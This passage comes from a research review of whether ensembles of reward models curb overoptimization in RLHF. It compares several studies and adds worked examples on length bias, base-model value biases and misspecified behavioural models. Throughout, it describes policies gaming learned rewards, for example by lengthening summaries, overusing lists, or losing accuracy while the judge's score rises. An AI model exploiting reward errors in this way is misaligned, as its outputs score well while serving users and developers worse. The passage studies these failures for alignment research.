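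The aggregation rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only on TL;DR with smaller models, which Eisenstein and colleagues take as a sign that high variance was a bigger problem there. This fits Coste and colleagues' PPO results, where the variance penalty helped most with tiny reward models and noisy labels. When the ensemble members are more accurate, pessimistic rules may discard more useful information than noise.

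For RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of λ, the price of moving away from the starting model. These are the average rewards on TL;DR according to T5-XXL, again with the mean as the aggregation rule:

| Member size and reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220M, finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
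| 220M, pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770M, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770M, finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770M, pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3B, single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3B, finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3B, pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

A fall from left to right indicates overoptimization. At 220M, every method overoptimized. At 770M, single models and the finetune ensemble overoptimized, but the pretrain ensemble did not. At 3B, none of the three overoptimized on this task, though single models did slightly on Helpfulness.

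With 220M models, the ensembles mostly limited the damage from a badly chosen λ. When each method uses its best λ in the table, the rewards are nearly the same (−0.40, −0.39 and −0.34). At 3B the benefit was larger, because no value of λ brought single models close to the ensembles. It is unclear how much pretraining seeds add at that size, since the figures have no error bars and replacing the mean with the median at λ = 0.01 lowers the finetune ensemble's reward from 2.36 to 2.21 but raises the pretrain ensemble's from 2.37 to 2.43.

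In the remaining task Eisenstein and colleagues tested, language models wrote summaries that had to be consistent with a source text, and the reward models learned from labelled examples instead of preferences. Ensembles helped only a little, and it hardly mattered whether their members differed in pretraining. The researchers suspect that every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

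### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles with a pessimistic rule can effectively prevent overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce it without eliminating it. The benefits may be closer in size than these conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues compare ensembles with single reward models directly, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues compare each with the starting model. If win rates between policies followed the Bradley-Terry model, dividing two policies' odds against the starting model would give the odds of one beating the other. At 3B on TL;DR, the odds against the starting model are 9.0 for the pretrain ensemble, 6.9 for the finetune ensemble and 5.8 for a single model. The pretrain ensemble would then beat a single model about 61% of the time, and the finetune ensemble about 54%. Coste and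 colleagues' 44-million-parameter ensembles won about 58% of the time, with far more answers to choose from.

The studies also differ in other ways, and only some of these vary within a single study:

| Difference | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues | Which study varies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold reward model | People | Neither |
| Added label noise | 0% or 25% | None | Coste and colleagues |
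| What differs between members | Reward-training seed | Reward-training seed, or pretraining seed as well | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Judge of the results | The gold model that made the labels | T5-XXL and PaLM 2 | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| How reward is traced against KL | During one run | One finished policy for each λ | Neither |

Added noise cannot explain why Coste and colleagues' results were more favourable than Eisenstein and colleagues', because it made the plain mean overoptimize in best-of-n. Variety among ensemble members cannot explain it either, since Coste and colleagues' members differed only in the reward-training seed, which was the weaker design in Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison. Reward-model size does not fully explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues' ensembles of 7- and 44-million-parameter models worked while Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles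 of 220-million-parameter models failed.

The choice of judge probably affects the results. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization in policies trained with 3B reward models when the judge comparing their answers was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, than when it was T5-XXL, which had. PaLM 2 still rated ensembles above single models. In best-of-n, this advantage was statistically significant on both tasks, while pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles only on TL;DR. Coste and colleagues' judge was the model that had produced the labels. If it overvalues long answers, for example, a reward model that learns to do the same is correct by definition. People's biases therefore can't be counted as mistakes in such an experiment, and neither study asked people to judge the final policies.

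The effect of synthetic labels is harder to isolate. The gold model is a neural network, so its preferences may be easier for smaller networks to learn than those of many different people. To test this, an experimenter could train the same reward models on human labels and on gold labels for the same pairs of answers, then have one independent judge compare the resulting policies.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out a problem with following one PPO run as its KL divergence grows. Partway through training, the policy may not have reached the highest reward available at that distance from the starting model, or found the reward model's worst mistakes. Coste and colleagues extended their runs with noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01 from 3,000 steps to 10,000, and the ensembles' performance stayed stable. This makes it less likely that their results came from stopping too early, but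 they did not train policies to convergence across a range of penalties.

### Cheaper ensembles

Ahmed and colleagues found that their three linear heads did about as well as three separate reward models. They also compared the heads with a single reward model, running PPO for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimization and averaging over three seeds. With the single model, the score from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model rose and then fell. The three heads reduced this overoptimization.

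Both ensembles used the minimum, so the result doesn't show that averaging several heads, which is equivalent to using a single head, would work as well. Ahmed and colleagues chose three heads because they thought Coste and colleagues had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues do report a gain from the fourth. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that too many heads may add more noise than useful variety. That could happen with the minimum, which becomes more pessimistic as members are added, but averaging more heads trained in the same way should not increase the noise.

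Ensembles of low-rank adapters are another option that uses fewer computing resources. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, work on them has varied only the finetuning, so these ensembles lack the gain from varying the pretraining seed.

### Weighting answers by their variance

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues finetuned GPT-2, an early language model, using the mean of their ten heads. They trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a KL penalty that grows with the variance of each answer's scores. A larger reward model based on Llama-3-8B judged the results:

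| Result over 80 policies | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the reward between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of policies worse than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The averages are not significantly different, but the variance-aware policies were much more consistent. If the rewards are roughly Gaussian, the starting model's reward works out to about 0.16 from either column. The variance-aware policies therefore improved on it by at least as much as the others, so their consistency isn't just a result of staying close to the starting model.

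A stronger penalty could still explain part of the result. In the algorithm as printed, ordinary PPO gives the penalty a weight of 1, while the variance-aware version uses the variance as the weight. On RewardBench, the heads' median variances were all above 3.8. If GPT-2's answers had similar variances, the variance-aware penalty was about four times as strong as ordinary PPO's on a typical answer. Comparing the variance-aware penalty with a constant penalty of the same average strength would show whether adjusting the penalty to each answer helps.

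All 160 policies also appear to have used the same ensemble. If so, the spread between them comes from policy training, and retraining the ten heads could increase it. The paper's other experiments used scores from prompted language models instead of ensembles.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it tests each method at several limits on how far the policy may move. Banerjee and colleagues replace the mean score r̄ of each answer with

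$$\frac{\bar r - c}{s^2}$$

where s² is the variance across heads and c is an average of the scores for that prompt, with more weight on answers whose variance is low. Suppose three answers have mean scores of 4, 3 and 1 and variances of 8, 1 and 1. Then c is about 2.1, and the new scores are 0.24, 0.88 and −1.12. The policy now favours the second answer, because the members disagree so much about the first.

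In simulations where the errors were unbiased noise, as the theory assumes, adjusting for variance reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 16–19% to 5–7%. For language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained twenty heads on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 9,691 human preference pairs. They then finetuned two policies and judged them with the AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues had used as their gold model. The table gives the probability that the finetuned policy was worse than the starting one:

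| Policy and objective | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, mean | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B, mean − 0.1 × variance | 16% | 20% | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B, divided by variance | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean − 0.1 × variance | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divided by variance | 7% | 6% | 5% |

Dividing the reward by the variance helped Qwen greatly and Pythia moderately. Subtracting a multiple of the variance made almost no difference, although Coste and colleagues had found it useful. The multiplier of 0.1 may have been too small for the scale of these rewards, and the predictions of heads on one shared network may differ too little on the errors that matter.

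Both papers by Banerjee and colleagues use the ensemble mean as the baseline, so they test variance weighting, not whether averaging beats a single reward model. They do show that averaging doesn't guarantee improvement. The twenty heads agreed with human preferences 58.6% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. At the loosest limit, optimizing their mean was more likely to make Qwen worse than better.

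## Which errors does averaging leave in place?

Eisenstein and colleagues compared language models before and after RLHF and found five large changes for the worse that reward-model ensembles did not prevent. The reward was the mean score of five 770M-parameter reward models, each pretrained with a different random seed.

| Task and measure | Preference data | After RLHF against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
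| Assistant replies: share containing a list | About 8%, preferred and rejected alike | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries: length | Preferred ones slightly longer | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries: text shared with the post | Preferred ones share slightly more | Doubled |
| Factual summaries: length | No preference data | Fell rapidly |
| Factual summaries: use of numbers | No preference data | Fell rapidly |

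The third row may add little to the second. It measures the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the post and the summary, and a summary twice as long has about twice as many characters that could match.

Policies trained on single members changed in similar ways, but only three of the five members led to policies that used lists in about half of their answers. An average can pass on an error that some members don't have. If three members add 1 undeserved point for a list and two add none, the mean still adds 0.6 and the median adds 1. Taking the minimum adds nothing, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that it worked worse overall.

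### How a small correlation grows

All the members learned from the same comparisons, in which people slightly preferred longer summaries. RLHF can turn such a slight preference into a large change. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the starting model's summaries have Gaussian lengths with a mean of 100 characters and a standard deviation of 30. Each member's score rises by w for every extra character and depends on nothing else. Multiplying the Gaussian by the exponential moves its mean by 30²w/λ. With λ = 0.1 and these invented values of w, the average lengths are:

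| Reward | w | Average length after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.006 | 154 |
| Member 2 | 0.008 | 172 |
| Member 3 | 0.010 | 190 |
| Member 4 | 0.012 | 208 |
| Member 5 | 0.014 | 226 |
| Mean of all five | 0.010 | 190 |

Averaging avoids the risk of happening to train on member 5, but training on the averaged reward still nearly doubles summary length. Yet with a reward of 0.01 per character, a summary 10 characters longer than an equally good rival wins only 52.5% of the time. The new average length is three standard deviations above the old one, so the data contain almost no comparisons at that length that could correct the trend.

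In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, averaging worked because each ensemble member gave unvisited cells nearly random scores. But if the members have all learned to reward length, they can all apply that rule to texts far longer than any they have seen, so averaging can leave the error in place.

Averaging more runs would not remove this error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a convergence rate for averages of rewards drawn independently from one distribution, such as rewards from different training runs. In the length example, such an average approaches 0.010 per character instead of the correct value, zero.

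The lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected answers contained them equally often. The members may have learned to reward something that tends to accompany lists, such as thoroughness, but Eisenstein and colleagues don't trace the cause.

### Biased labels and missing comparisons

Random labelling mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones. If annotators reverse a quarter of their choices at random, an answer that should win 80% of comparisons still wins 65%, so enough data would recover the right order. If annotators overrate confident answers, more data only makes the ensemble members more likely to learn that bias.

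Labeled examples can also be unrepresentative of the text that a reward model will later score. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller models, then tested them on other preference datasets. One Qwen model, trained on a set of harmlessness comparisons, was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on held-out pairs from the same set, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another safety dataset.

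Le and colleagues improved transfer in many cases by penalizing changes to the pretrained model's internal features. But one model trained this way was more accurate than its teacher on familiar data and 2.61 points less accurate on another dataset, which shows that a model can have good held-out accuracy and still transfer poorly. The results don't show whether an ensemble would transfer better, because the researchers averaged accuracies over three seeds but did not combine the models' scores or compare against an ensemble.

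If every ensemble member overrates long answers, a developer could subtract a length penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that this can replace one bias with another. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a single reward model, with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four seeds for each. The penalties shortened the answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Confidence and accuracy did not change without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

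Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature (substitution), even if the true reward of those answers is known. To find out, a developer has to examine what the newly trained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Their RLHF experiment used one reward model, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble would make substitution more or less likely.

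### Features from the base model

Finetuning doesn't erase what a base model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom.

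To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stabilized without closing. Larger datasets reduced the gap, and mitigating it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more. A pair of reward models trained by others still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's abilities, and this term may have preserved its biases too. Le and colleagues' penalty might have the same drawback, because features that help a reward model transfer may also carry unwanted values.

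Christian and colleagues did not test ensembles, but their results identify an error that new finetuning seeds are unlikely to remove. A difference between Gemma and Llama shows that the base model matters, but not which one is wrong, because people disagree about whether love or freedom is greater.

Reward models can also rely on fragile features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording two answers without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference between them. Adding a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one can also reverse it. The paper attributes these reversals to features that predict preferences in the training data but change easily with the wording, and it suppresses those features inside the reward model.

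The method analyses and corrects one reward model at a time, so its results don't show how many members of an ensemble would fail on the same rewordings. Each rewording targets the words that most affect one model's score, and another member's score might depend more on different words. A researcher could create rewordings using one member and count how many of the others also reverse their preference. If most did, averaging would offer little protection against these failures.

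### A wrong assumption about behaviour

IRL has a further source of shared error. To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, a rule for how an agent with a given reward would act. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when this rule is wrong. Let g be the rule that the agent really follows, f the rule that the algorithm assumes, and R\* the true reward. With unlimited data, the algorithm converges to a reward R_H that satisfies

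$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The left side of the equation is the behaviour the algorithm predicts from its recovered reward, and the right side is the observed behaviour. If f and g differ, a reward can fit perfectly and still be wrong. The equation doesn't contain a random seed, so every run that converges satisfies the same wrong condition.

For example, suppose an agent discounts the future by γ = 0.9 per step and is indifferent between a small prize now and a large one in ten steps. If the small prize is worth 1, the large one must be worth 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.87. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.95 infers 1/0.95¹⁰, or 1.67. Ten runs would all return 1.67, so averaging them would leave the error in place. If the agent could choose between the large prize and a medium one worth 2, both available immediately, the recovered reward would favour the medium prize, even though the agent values the large one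 more.

Some wrong assumptions are harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann rationality, the noisy-choice model that Ramachandran and Amir use, recovers a reward with the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must also rank all policies correctly, the algorithm can be wrong only about how random the agent is. If the algorithm assumes a perfectly optimal agent, no deviation from optimal behavior is safe. None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the discount rate or the environment's transition probabilities are wrong.

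In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that small mistakes in the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities would probably have small effects. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies the same way, to 1, if the rankings are opposite. However close the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities are to the true ones, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for every reward.

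A slight error in the observed behaviour can be even more damaging. An agent that chooses A over B 50.25% of the time slightly prefers A, but an estimate of 49.75% implies that it prefers B. All runs on the same demonstrations share that sampling error, though collecting new demonstrations would change it.

These are worst-case results. The distance also ignores scale, so reversing a weak preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. In the prize example, assuming γ = 0.91 gives the large prize a value of 2.57, which is still above 2. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of the worst cases, provided the set still contains the true reward. Neither paper tests repeated training runs.

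### Do more varied members help?

Supporters of ensembles can reply that an error is shared only because the members are too similar. If members had different base models, data or objectives, some of what is now shared error would differ between them. Suppose that an ensemble has M members divided equally among K base models. Let c² be the variance of the error common to all of them, f² the variance of the error specific to a base model, and s² the variance specific to a run. If these parts are independent, the error variance of the average is

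$$c^2 + \frac{f^2}{K} + \frac{s^2}{M}$$

With invented values of c² = 0.3, f² = 0.3 and s² = 0.4:

| Ensemble | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 |
| Ten members, one base model | 0.64 |
| Two members, two base models | 0.65 |
| Ten members, five base models | 0.40 |
| Ten members, ten base models | 0.37 |

If the base models' errors are independent, as the formula assumes, two members with different base models do almost as well here as ten with the same one. But Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen favour relationship words even more strongly than those built on Gemma, so adding a Qwen-based model to a Gemma-based ensemble could strengthen that bias.

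The best evidence that variety among reward models helps comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who improved win rates by varying the models' pretraining seeds. All five unwanted changes in their study still occurred with an ensemble that varied those seeds.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve school maths problems, using four models as judges. The judges were the Qwen model itself and a frozen model from each of the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when judging each solution. It was smoother than the reward from one judge, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. These judges were general language models answering a prompt, not reward models trained on preferences, but the result shows that different model families can share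 errors that a policy can exploit.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tried to measure how much independent information a varied ensemble contains. Four judges reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. But Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes inflate that correlation. If that judge were as noisy as the others, even four independent judges would appear to reduce the variance only as much as 1.6.

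Afrin and Shihab propose using two reference judges with unrelated errors to remove this distortion, but such judges are hard to find. The two they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Their tests also can't show whether mixing judges from different families helps, because both their two-judge ensembles came from a single family.

In another test, a weak language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems with known answers. For 44 problems, at least one solution was correct. Averaging five judges' scores picked out a correct solution for 12 of those 44, about three more than a typical single judge did. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain mean, within the margin of error.

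There is less evidence on varying the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset and used one for RLHF. Both models' scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point. The second model therefore didn't share all of the errors of the one used for RLHF, and averaging the two might have reduced those errors. The experiment couldn't detect errors that both models shared because of the same pretraining data or the same labellers.

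Varying the objective could help if the errors point in opposite directions. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on preferences made summaries longer, while those trained to check factual consistency made them shorter. Combining the two might keep the length more stable, though they didn't try it. The result would also depend on how the objectives were weighted, because the combined score would no longer estimate a single reward.

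In IRL, ensemble members could assume different discount rates. For the large prize, which is worth 2.87, assumed rates of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give values of 5.08, 2.87 and 1.67. Their average, 3.21, is much closer to the true value than 1.67 is, but only because the assumed rates lie on both sides of the true rate. Even if the average is wrong, the spread is useful because it shows how strongly the result depends on the assumed discount rate, which new seeds would never vary.

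Greater variety also has drawbacks. Members with different base models can't share one frozen network, as Banerjee and colleagues' ten heads do, and can't be combined by averaging their weights. Using published base models avoids the expense of pretraining, but some will be worse than others. If two members' errors are independent, their unweighted average beats the better member only if the worse member's error variance is less than three times the better member's.

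If ensemble members share a base model, giving each one separate data could increase the bias they inherit from it, which averaging can't remove. Eight members that divide 106,000 comparisons get about 13,000 each. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on that few comparisons kept more of their base model's bias than those trained on all 106,000.
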